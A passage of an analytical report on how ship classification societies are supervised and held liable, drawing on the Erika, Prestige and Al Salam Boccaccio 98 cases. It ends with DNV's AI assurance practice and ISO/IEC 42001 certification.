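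According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, RINA's own investigation pointed instead to an initial crack low in the hull that was "misjudged and mishandled" for 18 hours. RINA had an obvious interest in directing attention to those final hours. The CPEM agreed that the hull had not simply collapsed under its overall load, and it faulted the master for not following the ship's pollution emergency plan. But it attributed the structural failure to poor maintenance and corrosion, and considered the repairs at Bijela another decisive factor. It concluded that nothing could have saved the ship by then.

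The CPEM had no mandate to assign blame. According to the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion during its 1999 surveys. The courts later held RINA liable.

### Seven more inspections

In the *Erika*'s final year, oil companies or their inspectors examined it seven times to decide whether to charter it or admit it to their terminals. Port state control officers also inspected it at least once a year, and detained it in 1996 and 1997.

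None of these inspectors examined the structure inside the Erika's ballast tanks. Tankers usually receive these visits in port while loading or unloading, when it is hard to enter the tanks. The inspectors therefore relied on class documents and what the master told them. BP's inspector, for example, noted from the records that steel in the No. 2 tanks was up to 26 per cent thinner. In May 1999, Italian officers carried out an "extended" port inspection that covered only certificates. They found no deficiencies, which lowered the ship's priority for further inspection.

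These checks looked independent, but they all depended on the classification society's assessment of the hull. The master relied on it too. He knew the tanks were badly corroded, but also that an IACS society had recently given the ship its highest class.

The *Erika* was one of eight similar ships, most of which had suffered structural problems. IACS members classed all eight, but the CPEM found that the societies had not exchanged information about the ships.

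### Why a strict society can lose clients

If a surveyor orders expensive repairs, the owner pays for the steel and loses income while the ship is in the yard. The benefits go largely to other people, such as the crew and those who live on the coast. An owner who resents the cost can move the ship to another society, which is called class-hopping. The first society then loses its survey fees for the rest of the ship's life, and perhaps the fees from the owner's other ships too.

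Smeele and Stevens compare classification societies to credit rating agencies and to accountants who audit the companies that pay them. The conflict of interest arises because the shipowner bears the cost of a strict survey and also chooses the surveyor.

A conflict of interest can exist without bribery or a dishonest surveyor. RINA's surveyor in Aliaga wrote a damning report, but head office made the final decision. Commercial pressure can affect choices that each seem reasonable, such as how much steel to replace or whether to postpone a measurement for two months. Whether it affected RINA's choices is uncertain. The CPEM said only that the societies' freedom to act was "undoubtedly limited by the socio-economic context" of this kind of shipping.

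After the accident, critics complained that class-hopping was too easy (*Others sink in Erika's wake*, Liability Risk and Insurance). Several forces discourage class-hopping, but each had weaknesses in this case.

Insurers, charterers and ports rely on class, so an owner gains little by moving to a society they don't trust. This discourages owners from using disreputable societies, but it does less to maintain standards among reputable ones, and the *Erika* was classed only by reputable societies. A society's reputation also responds slowly to poor inspections, because a neglected ship may survive for years or sink after it has moved to another society.

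Flag states can overrule a lenient society, but they may be lenient themselves. RINA had certified the safety management of Panship, the company that ran the *Erika*. After new audits in August 1999, RINA recommended that Malta suspend the certificate, but Malta did not act. Here the private certifier was stricter than the state, but it could not withdraw the certificate itself. Panship gave it up voluntarily in February 2000, two months after the ship sank.

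In 1998, IACS also had a transfer agreement that required a ship's new society to take over its predecessor's outstanding demands. The CPEM recommended that the old society also hand over its complete file on the ship, and that societies warn one another about serious problems in sister ships.

### The EU becomes a supervisor

The EU has had common rules for classification societies since 1994. After the accident, it strengthened them in three groups of laws known as the Erika packages. The first tightened the rules on societies and port inspections and sped up the phase-out of single-hull tankers. The second created the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) in 2002. The third, in 2009, included *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009*, which is still the basis for supervising the societies.

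An EU country may authorise a society to do statutory work only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has recognised that society. The country requests recognition, and it and the Commission together assess the society's staff, experience, rules and independence. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control the society, and it may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. It may not survey a ship if it has business or family links to the owner. Under these conditions, the shipowner still chooses and pays the society.

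The Commission must reassess each society at least every two years, with support from EMSA, whose inspectors visit offices and ships. They may inspect ships at random, including those under construction or flying non-EU flags. Each society's contracts must require owners to let the inspectors on board.

If the Commission finds a problem, it first orders the society to correct it by a deadline. It can fine a society for serious or repeated failures that reveal serious shortcomings in its systems, or for deliberately misleading the assessors. It can add periodic penalties if the society delays, but the total may not exceed 5 per cent of the society's average annual turnover from the regulated work over the previous three years. A society that tries to insure itself against a fine loses its recognition.

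The Commission must also withdraw recognition if a society's repeated and serious failures create an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. The power to fine was important because a regulator may hesitate to use a measure as drastic as withdrawal. But the detailed rules for fines and withdrawal came only in 2014, according to EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety*.

When a ship changes class, the regulation also requires the old society to hand over the ship's complete history, as the CPEM had recommended. The owner must deal with everything overdue before the new society issues certificates, as under IACS's own procedure. Societies must take special precautions with ships aged 15 years or more. They must also report transfers, suspensions and conditions of class to the port inspectors' database within 72 hours, which makes it harder for an owner to escape a bad record by changing societies.

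Finally, the European Union required the societies to set up an independent body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality management. This body, QACE, reports its findings to flag states and the Commission, which also assesses QACE. But the societies must maintain the body that checks them, so it partly shares the conflict of interest they have with shipowners. Its certificates also cover only the societies' procedures, not individual surveys.

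### Scores for each society

Port state control provides evidence about classification societies that does not come from the societies. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) describes a then-new "name and shame" list of societies from the Paris MoU, under which 26 European countries and Canada coordinated their inspections of foreign ships at the time. The Paris MoU also publishes an annual table of the societies' performance, which covers three years of inspections and counts only detentions that inspectors link to a society's own work.

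The table compares each society with a benchmark of 2 per cent, allowing for chance. For a society with *N* inspections, the limits are:

Upper limit = 0.02*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*)

Lower limit = 0.02*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*)

A society with 1,000 inspections falls into the low or very low category if it has more than about 28 such detentions, rates as high if it has fewer than about 12, and rates as medium in between. Small societies have a harder time proving that they are good, because a society with fewer than about 180 inspections cannot reach the high category even with no detentions.

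Port authorities use the score of a ship's society, along with the ship's flag, age and history, to decide which ships to inspect. Clients of a society with a poor score therefore lose more time in port. The scores make a society's reputation measurable and give owners a reason to prefer societies with good records.

### When the Russian register left IACS

Membership of IACS is separate from recognition by governments, as the case of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping showed in 2022. IACS withdrew the register's membership on 11 March, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *International Ship Classification Body Withdraws Russia's Membership* (Schuler, 2022) reported that IACS, which is based in London, acted on legal advice about British sanctions. At least 75 per cent of members had to agree to the expulsion, according to ENGINE's *International classification council revokes Russian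 membership* (2022). The register called the decision illegitimate and prepared an appeal.

EU recognition did not end with it. For months, EU countries could still legally authorise the register to inspect their ships, even though it was under EU financial sanctions. The Lloyd's List article *Russian class society remains EU 'recognised organisation'* called this a "limbo state" and blamed divisions within the EU.

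The European Union withdrew the register's recognition on 6 October, almost seven months after the IACS vote, through a sanctions decision rather than a finding that the register had failed to meet safety standards. EU countries had about 90 days to cancel their authorisations, and most of the register's existing statutory certificates became invalid within six months, according to Lloyd's List. Malta then removed the register from its list, leaving eleven societies, according to the law firm GVZH's *The Removal of RMRS from Transport Malta's list of Authorised Classification Societies*. From April 2023 the EU also closed its ports to ships the register had certified, except in emergencies, according to the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Statement of October 7, 2022 in connection with the EU Council sanctions*.

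Losing membership therefore does not automatically end state recognition. We can infer little from this case about whether the EU would remove a large society for poor surveys, since the reason for removal was war. Removal is disruptive for owners, who must find another society and get new certificates within months. This makes withdrawal a powerful threat, but governments will be reluctant to carry it out against a society with thousands of ships.

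### What the data can show

The best direct evidence on class-hopping comes from *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011). The paper uses six years of port inspection data on 7,500 ships to test whether owners change flag or classification society to avoid future inspections. Its statistical model, a bivariate probit, jointly estimates the chance of each change and allows for unmeasured factors that influence both.

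Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, as were ships that had changed before. This fits both the fear that owners of poor ships shop around and the *Erika*'s history.

But it does not prove that the new society was more lenient. Old ships in bad condition may change hands more often, and a new owner may prefer a familiar society. An owner might also move to a better-rated society to attract fewer port inspections, and that society might insist on repairs first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which society each ship joined, what that society demanded and whether the ship was sold at the same time.

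Comparing detention rates is even riskier. Suppose that inspectors link 1 per cent of inspections of newer ships, and 8 per cent of inspections of older ones, to a detention caused by poor class work. These rates are invented and are the same for two societies, each with 1,000 inspections:

| | Newer ships | Older ships | Class-related detentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 900 | 100 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
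| Society B | 200 | 800 | 2 + 64 = 66 |

Society B has almost four times as many detentions as Society A and ranks far below it in the performance table, although the two do equally good work on ships of the same age.

Researchers can correct for age, size, ship type and flag by comparing similar ships, but correcting for the owner is much harder. Careful owners maintain their ships well and may choose societies with good reputations, so a society can look effective because of the clients it attracts. Flag causes a similar difficulty, since each flag state decides which societies to authorise, and an owner may change flag and society together.

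Detention rates also differ between the regional inspection regimes, mainly because of the port states and how they treat deficiencies rather than ships' age, size, flag, class or owner. In *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2017) used 32,206 inspections to examine whether the number and background of inspectors matter. If they do, a society's score depends partly on where its ships trade and who boards them.

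Casualties are closer to what the public cares about, but serious ones are rare, and they also depend on weather, crews and traffic. Researchers have measured an effect of port inspections on very serious casualties, though not on lesser ones. That evidence concerns port inspectors, so it does not show how much safety a particular classification society adds.

Existing studies can therefore identify ships and societies that deserve closer attention, but they cannot separate the society's effect from the owner's. Even a perfect correction for age and flag would not account for defects that port inspectors never see. Port inspectors examined the *Erika* twice after it joined RINA and did not detain it either time, so neither inspection would have counted against RINA in a score based on detentions.

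## The Prestige: who is liable when a certificate proves wrong

When a certified ship sinks, the people harmed may want the classification society to pay, especially if the shipowner cannot. Courts disagree about whether it must pay. In August 2012 an American court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) over the tanker *Prestige*. Less than a month later, France's Court of Cassation upheld the liability of another society, RINA, for the *Erika*.

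### The Prestige and its surveys

The *Prestige* was about 240 metres long, was built in 1976 and flew the Bahamian flag. ABS classed it for its whole working life, according to the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012). Its last five-year survey took place in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001, and its last annual survey in the United Arab Emirates a year later.

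On 13 November 2002, part of the *Prestige*'s internal structure failed off north-west Spain. Spain and Portugal refused the ship shelter, and it was towed back out into the Atlantic (De Bruyne, *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*, 2019). It sank six days later, 140 miles from the coast. gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in 'Prestige' Liability Suit* (2012) puts the spill at about 63,000 tons of oil.

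Spain blamed the wall between a central cargo tank and a starboard wing tank that could hold either cargo or ballast. A similar wall had given way on the *Erika*.

### Why Spain lost

Spain sued ABS in New York in May 2003. It sought $1 billion, according to *Firm Wins Appeal Upholding Dismissal of Spain's $1B Oil Spill Suit* (2012), a notice from Hughes Hubbard & Reed, the law firm that defended ABS. A district judge dismissed the case in 2008 because an international convention on oil pollution decides which countries' courts may hear such claims, The SandBar, a legal newsletter, reported at the time. The appeal court revived the case in 2009. In 2010 the district judge dismissed it again, ruling that ABS owed Spain no duty of care, and Spain appealed.

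Spain argued that a coastal country cannot inspect every ship that passes, so it has to rely on classification societies. But it conceded that societies should be exempt from liability to outsiders for ordinary negligence. It therefore had to prove recklessness, which it defined as disregarding an obvious and unjustifiably high risk of harm that ABS should have known about.

Spain also wanted American law to apply, so it had to show that the wrongdoing took place at ABS's American headquarters. It could not win by proving only that a survey in China or the Emirates was careless.

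Much of Spain's evidence came from ABS's own attempts at reform. After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed new rules to the other leading societies and announced that they were needed "immediately". Spain argued that ABS was reckless not to adopt three of them at once:

- **Annual inspections inside ballast tanks on ships over 15 years old.** The appeal judges noted that this rule would not have covered the tank that failed, because it could also carry cargo. ABS concluded in October 2001, after an accident to another tanker, that such tanks needed the same inspections. The judges did not think it reckless that ABS had not changed its rules by the following May.
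- **Two surveyors at major surveys.** ABS adopted this rule with effect from 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige*'s five-year survey ended. Only one surveyor at a time had attended that survey.
- **Computer analysis of metal fatigue in older ships.** An ABS subsidiary sold such a program, called SafeHull, but no society was then using one in surveys of existing ships.

The subsidiary had run SafeHull on two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*, and found areas prone to fatigue and corrosion. ABS did not pass the results to the *Prestige*'s surveyors. ABS's chief surveyor testified that ships built from the same drawings age differently, depending on their cargo, routes and the temperature of the water. Spain offered no evidence that the three ships had similar service histories.

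ABS's headquarters renewed the certificate after reading a summary of the steel thickness measurements, without waiting for the full report, but the judges found no evidence that relying on the regional office's review was reckless. Spain also said the ship's master had faxed a warning of grave structural problems in August 2002. ABS disputed this, and in any case the fax was addressed to its subsidiary. Spain could not show that anyone at ABS itself had read it.

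The judges concluded that no reasonable jury could find ABS reckless on this evidence. They did not decide whether a classification society can ever owe a duty to a coastal country, so the ruling did not give societies immunity. Still, the case shows how hard it is for an outsider to prove recklessness when decisions are spread across several offices and companies.

The judges seem right to have been cautious about the reform proposals. If a society could lose $1 billion because it had publicly proposed stricter rules before adopting them, it would have a strong reason to keep its proposals private.

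### The cargo of the Nicholas H

The leading British case, which did not involve recklessness, concerned the bulk carrier *Nicholas H*, whose hull cracked in February 1986 on a voyage from South America to Italy. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, now ClassNK, recommended permanent repairs in dry dock at Puerto Rico. The owners objected because it meant unloading the cargo. The surveyor changed his mind and accepted temporary welding. The ship sailed on 2 March. The new welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank on 9 March.

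The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but the law limited the shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, and the owner paid about $500,000. The cargo owners sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million. The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that the surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship. They had to decide only whether the society owed the cargo owners a duty of care.

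In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords held by four votes to one that a classification society did not owe a duty of care to the owners of cargo lost when a ship it had surveyed sank. English law recognises such a duty only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties were closely enough connected, and it would be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one. Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, accepted the first condition, assumed the second and rejected the third.

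Lord Steyn's main reason was that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. If cargo owners could recover the rest of their loss from the society, it would pass the cost on to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of their limited liability. He also feared that societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and any of them could lead to a claim.

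Lord Lloyd dissented. The surveyor knew the ship was loaded and that the cargo would be lost if it sank. Lord Lloyd saw no evidence that insurance would become much more expensive, and pointed out that competition might stop societies from passing on the cost. A vice-president of the society doubted that it could survive such claims, but Lord Lloyd was sceptical.

The figures in the judgment partly support his scepticism. Losing one claim of $5.7 million every year would cost the society about $393 for each of its 14,500 surveys. Losing a $1 billion claim every year would cost almost $69,000 per survey. Societies could probably have absorbed claims for ordinary cargoes, but claims for oil spills would have been harder to absorb.

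In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal limited this ruling by holding that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The judges distinguished physical injury from the loss of cargo that its owner could insure. An English court might therefore treat a drowned passenger's family differently from the owners of the *Nicholas H*'s cargo.

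### RINA and the Erika

France treated the *Erika* oil spill as a crime. Investigators could gather evidence for the prosecution, and those harmed by the oil could claim damages in the same proceedings. In 2008 the Paris criminal court convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total and the two men who controlled and managed the ship. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2010, as did the Court of Cassation on 25 September 2012.

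RINA relied on the international convention on oil pollution. The convention directs claims to the shipowner, who must carry insurance, and protects several other groups, including people who perform services for the ship. They lose that protection if they cause the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage will probably result. The Court of Cassation found that RINA had been reckless in this sense by keeping the ship in class despite signs of serious corrosion, so the convention could not protect it.

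RINA also claimed the immunity of Malta, the ship's flag state, because it had issued statutory certificates on Malta's behalf. The French courts held that RINA had waived any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. RINA and the other defendants were jointly liable for about €200 million in damages, so a claimant could collect its full award from any of them.

Spain and France both had to address recklessness, but France had a stronger case because RINA's surveyor had noted wear in the ballast tanks shortly before the *Erika* broke up. Spain had to show that managers in Houston ignored an obvious danger in a ship that surveyors had examined in Asia.

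### Can a private society borrow a state's immunity?

The French decision left open what would happen if a society claimed immunity in time. RINA did so after the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing 1,097 people, according to Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation in *Judgment No 28180-20* (2020), a ruling in the same dispute. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its headquarters. RINA argued that it had certified the ferry on Panama's behalf, and that an Italian court could not judge another country's sovereign acts.

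The Genoa court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, for guidance. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA and Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (2020), the judges held that a classification society is immune only if it used public powers, meaning powers that private parties do not ordinarily have. Acting for a state or for a public purpose is not enough.

RINA had apparently used no public powers. It worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner and checked the ferry against technical requirements that Panama chose and interpreted. If RINA withdrew a certificate, the law required the ship to stop sailing, and RINA had no discretion over that consequence. The Court of Justice left it to the Genoa court to verify these facts.

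The judges also cited the preamble to *Directive 2009/15/EC*, the EU law on how member states work with classification societies. The preamble describes immunity as a prerogative that states cannot delegate. The directive did not apply to Panama, but the judges took it as evidence of how EU lawmakers understood the principle. A legislature can still protect private certifiers by statute, as some American lawmakers propose for AI verifiers.

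### Caps in contracts and in EU law

Classification societies use contracts to limit their liability to clients. For many years, DNV's rules limited compensation for proven negligence to ten times the fee for the service, up to a maximum of $2 million. A shipowner who paid $20,000 for a survey could therefore recover at most $200,000. Contracts may also require the owner to indemnify (reimburse) the society if someone else sues it.

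American judges have been sympathetic to such limits. In 1993, the owner of the cruise ship *Sundancer* sought $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000 for its work. The court rejected the claim, partly because it was so much larger than the fee, and held that a shipowner cannot treat a class certificate as a guarantee that the ship is sound.

A contractual cap does not bind people who never agreed to it, such as cargo owners and coastal residents. Okere (2007), in *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*, links cargo owners' lawsuits against societies to the limitation clauses in shipowners' contracts. The *Nicholas H* case fit this pattern, although the limit in that case came from legislation.

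EU law deals separately with statutory work. Under *Directive 2009/15/EC*, a member state's agreement with a society must let the state recover money from it if a court holds the state liable for a marine casualty that the society caused. The amount depends on how badly the society behaved:

| Society's conduct | Harm | What the state can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence | Death, injury or property damage | The society's full share of the loss, as decided by the court |
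| Other negligence or recklessness | Death or injury | The society's share, which the state may cap at €4 million or more |
| Other negligence or recklessness | Property damage | The society's share, which the state may cap at €2 million or more |

Suppose a court orders a member state to pay €50 million for property damage caused entirely by a society's ordinary negligence. If the state has chosen the lowest permitted cap, it recovers €2 million and taxpayers bear the other €48 million. The directive covers only claims by the state against the society, so it does not cap what victims can recover if they sue the society directly.

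### Does liability make certifiers more careful?

De Bruyne argues that the threat of damages encourages societies to inspect carefully, because they then bear some of the cost of a bad certificate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra tank inspection costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $1 billion oil spill by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is:

$1 billion × 0.0001 = $100,000

The inspection is worthwhile, but if the law caps the society's liability at $2 million, the inspection saves the society only $200 in expected damages. Removing the cap may not be enough. A society with $100 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay more than $100 million, so the inspection saves it $10,000, half the cost of the inspection. Insurance would help to pay the victims, but it would encourage care only if insurers charged careless societies more.

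The evidence that liability works this way comes mostly from other fields. De Bruyne cites research by Zabinski and Black, who found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose after American states capped damages for medical malpractice. Other studies have found that liability does not always change behaviour as expected. De Bruyne thinks liability should affect classification societies more than it affects drivers, for example, because societies are commercial organisations that can weigh costs and benefits. He also argues that the societies' work for flag states weakens the effect.

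The main argument against liability is that it might drive certifiers out of business, but so far it has not. RINA had half a billion in turnover and 4,600 employees in 2022, ten years after the *Erika* judgment (la Repubblica, 2022). RINA's survival does not prove that a society could survive an unlimited claim, because it shared liability for the *Erika* with Total, one of the world's largest oil companies. A smaller society that had to pay $1 billion alone would probably fail.

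There is less evidence about whether liability makes societies defensive. Lord Steyn worried that societies facing liability would refuse to survey dangerous ships. Refusal could be useful if it forced an owner to repair or scrap a ship, but harmful if the owner moved to a weaker society. Researchers would need records of refused ships to tell which happens more often. The EU also tightened its supervision of the societies after the *Erika* sank, so any later improvement in their work could have come from supervision or from liability.

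The ferry case is a better test of the fear that liability shifts blame away from the owner and crew. On 17 September 2026 the Genoa court ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives of the dead, according to inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026).

The court found that water used to fight a fire had collected in the ferry's garage and made the ship lean to starboard. The captain filled the port ballast tanks to correct this. The tanks' air vents, unusually, opened into the garage instead of over the side, so the overflow flooded the ship and capsized it. The court blamed RINA for not ensuring that the ship's documents warned about the vents. The emergency manuals were also in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read. The judge therefore treated the captain's mistake as a result of RINA's negligence,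 which he called the main cause of the sinking.

RINA strongly disagrees, saying that two technical inquiries, including the flag state's, attributed the loss to the owner and captain. *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (2026) also quotes a more cautious passage from the report by the court's own experts, in which they wrote that RINA certainly did not cause the ship to capsize, but that its negligence had allowed dangerous management to continue. On that view, the owner deserves much of the blame, but a society that approves emergency instructions should still notice when the crew cannot read them. The judgment does not excuse the owner, who had already paid compensation in Egypt.

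Compensation through liability has been slow. *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* (Moizo and Sansa, 2026) reports that the relatives won their first judgment more than 20 years after the ferry sank, and that RINA had still not paid by late November 2026. The delay also weakens deterrence, because the managers who approve a ship's manuals may have retired long before a court holds their classification society responsible.

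## DNV's move from ships to AI systems

In 2013, a year after France's highest court upheld RINA's liability for the *Erika*, the US National Academies presented classification societies as an example for regulators of offshore drilling. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 had killed eleven people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling in US federal waters, had to work out how to get operators to use the best and safest technology available. DNV has since tried to apply its methods to systems that contain AI.

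### Class as a model for oil wells

The National Academies saw two practices of classification societies as worth copying in offshore drilling. Societies follow a ship through its whole life, from design review to surveys in service, and the same sequence could suit blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well in an emergency. Societies also keep large databases of the damage their surveyors find and use them to revise their rules. A similar database for drilling could combine records of failures in American waters with those from Brazil, Africa, Norway and the United Kingdom.

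The report overstated the classification societies' independence. It said that they "have no conflict of interest with the parties that they serve", including builders and operators. Its account of classification cited IACS's own introduction and two anniversary histories, one published by ABS and the other by Lloyd's Register. All three publishers had little reason to discuss shipowners who switch societies to avoid repairs.

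Regulators adopted parts of the idea, though the report deserves little credit for the failure database, which the Bureau had already assigned to a new Ocean Energy Safety Institute. In 2016 the Bureau's well control rule required operators to report failures of blowout preventers. It also provided for outside verifiers approved by the Bureau, much as flag states authorise classification societies. A 2019 revision dropped the approval requirement and let operators use independent third parties.

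### DNV's recommended practices for AI

DNV began with the EU's AI law in mind. In January 2023, more than a year before the law was final, the World Economic Forum's *How to trust systems with AI inside* (2023) said DNV's new guidance was meant for showing that AI systems conform to the law. That October, DNV (2023) announced nine new or updated "recommended practices" for industrial AI. They cover data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins, which are computer models of physical equipment.

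The main document is DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, which DNV published in September 2023. According to its official scope, the 73-page document describes how to set requirements for a particular system, gather evidence about it and show that it meets the requirements throughout its life. The scope excludes the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved.

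The practice distinguishes an AI component (a unit of software that performs a specific task) from an AI-enabled system (anything that relies on such a component). Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI* explains in its summary that DNV assesses the whole system because a component's faults affect people only through what the system does with them. An image classifier that mistakes a buoy for a bird does no harm in a photo album but could sink a boat that relies on it to navigate. The assessor also considers how much authority the component has and how closely people supervise it. DNV does not assume that more supervision is always safer, since software does some tasks better or faster than people.

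As a recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671 is guidance, and DNV cannot suspend a company for ignoring it. DNV's web page *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* invites any organisation to use the practice, including those that develop, sell or operate AI. A developer can therefore apply it to its own product, and a claim to have followed it does not mean that DNV checked anything. The same page calls the practice "invaluable in proving compliance with any laws or regulations", but the practice itself says it does not give legal advice on compliance.

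### The method, applied to a ferry

The clearest account of the method is *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), in which DNV engineers McGeorge and Glomsrud describe their work on a self-steering ferry.

They started with the stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in how the ferry behaves. These include passengers and people on other boats, but can also include people further away. Robotaxis, for example, have repeatedly obstructed emergency services, so people waiting for an ambulance are stakeholders in a robotaxi even if it is safe for its occupants and nearby pedestrians. Where interests conflict, as accuracy and privacy can, the assessor has to get the parties to agree on a trade-off.

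The engineers then tried to write a single structured argument that the ferry navigates safely, and failed. It needed too many steps and too many connections between them, and it depended on several companies that did not necessarily want to share all their details with one another. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), an earlier paper by the same engineers, reports that such arguments often fill up with inessential detail in industrial use.

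So they broke the problem up. The system model now consists of "contracts", a technique from software engineering. A contract is a pair:

K = (A, G)

Here G is something that a part of the system guarantees, and A is the set of assumptions it relies on. The part satisfies the contract if G holds whenever everything in A is true. In simplified form, the ferry's contracts look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
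|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location | Data on obstacles' size and predicted movement, and on the ferry's own state |
| Motion planning and control | A valid route, complete data on obstacles and the ferry, and a positioning system that obeys commands | The next target that keeps the ferry safe |
| Dynamic positioning | A target to steer for | The ferry reaches the target |
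| Company deploying the ferry | – | A valid route and a safe minimum distance |

Together, these contracts should ensure that the ferry keeps a safe distance from obstacles. The positioning system is very complex, but it had a proven record and others had already assured it, so the engineers could assume its guarantee held and concentrate on the new navigation software. A designer of a gas-fuelled ship similarly separates new parts from familiar ones.

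The risk model is modular as well. For each contract, the assessor asks whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions are true. For each link between contracts, the assessor asks whether one part could meet its guarantee without satisfying the assumptions of the part that depends on it. In a hypothetical case, a ferry's situational awareness software guarantees that it will report every object more than a metre across, while the planning software assumes that every obstacle is reported. The ferry could then hit a swimmer even though both parts work as specified.

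Next, the assessor links each claim to evidence. Each contract and each link gets its own module of the argument, which connects test results, simulations or engineering theory to the guarantee. McGeorge and Glomsrud require the evidence to be strong and objective. Strong evidence is relevant and sufficient. Evidence is objective if the people who produced it have guarded against errors such as those caused by bias or conflicts of interest.

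McGeorge and Glomsrud decline to put a number on confidence in the argument because they see no objective way to choose the probabilities. They also reject fixed scales that prescribe how much checking a given level of danger requires, because past experience is a poor guide when technology changes this fast. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment. A ship surveyor can compare the thickness of a steel plate with a published limit, but McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that different teams could build different arguments for the same system and that all of them could be acceptable. This latitude would help a client looking for a lenient reviewer.

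The last step is to keep reassessing the system. DNV's 2023 announcement called for assurance that is continuous, or at least as frequent as changes to the system. DNV repeated this in a March 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (DNV, 2026), which names four foundations for trustworthy AI: a model of the whole system, a modular risk model, claims tied to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes. The last includes real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and reassessment of the risks. According to its abstract, the paper also recommends integrating assurance with "MLOps", the routines developers use to train, test, release and monitor machine-learning models. Most of the four foundations were already in the 2023 practice, so the paper mostly restates the method.

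### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that the method makes AI systems safer. The ferry paper, written by DNV employees, explains how the engineers divided up the problem, but it does not report whether the ferry satisfied its contracts or whether the method found hazards that a conventional analysis would have missed. DNV notes that the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation included the practice in a portfolio of assurance techniques, but being listed there does not mean the practice was tested. Christian Agrell, who runs DNV's AI assurance programme, said in March 2026 that DNV was already working with companies, but he did not name any.

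DNV's researchers make more modest claims than its marketers. In the presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Hafver (2025) listed limited experience and knowledge among the difficulties of assuring AI.

McGeorge and Glomsrud's history of risk gives another reason for caution. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 boiler explosions on steamboats killed 2,562 people. Lawmakers made captains and owners responsible, but accident rates stayed high because neither group knew how to prevent the explosions. Rates fell only when engineers understood the causes and turned that knowledge into standards, almost a century after the first explosion. Engineers have this kind of knowledge about the ferry's positioning system but lack much of it for large language models, and a well-organised argument cannot supply it.

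### Certifying the organisation instead

A company that wants an AI certificate today will most likely be offered one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard dates from December 2023 and covers how an organisation runs its AI work, which DNV-RP-0671 leaves out. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. Like other management-system certificates, it usually lasts three years, with annual audits in between.

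The certificate does not describe how any model behaves. If a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, its auditor may confirm that staff must test each new version and that a manager must sign the results. The auditor does not have to find out how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the standard does not set a maximum rate. A company with excellent procedures could therefore follow them, document its decision, and still accept a risk that its customers would not.

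Two certified companies may also have different safeguards. In slides from a July 2026 webinar, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) describes the standard's requirements as "process-level" and its controls as selectable, and contrasts this with the design checks and testing that the EU AI Act requires for each high-risk system. A buyer should therefore ask which controls the company selected and which of its products the certificate covers.

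Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which sets requirements that include the competence of their auditors. BSI (2025) presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and warned that AI developers themselves offer many of the assurance services on sale in Britain. BSI's announcement could easily mislead buyers, because it calls ISO/IEC 42006 a standard for "AI system certification", although the certificates cover management systems and not the AI systems themselves.

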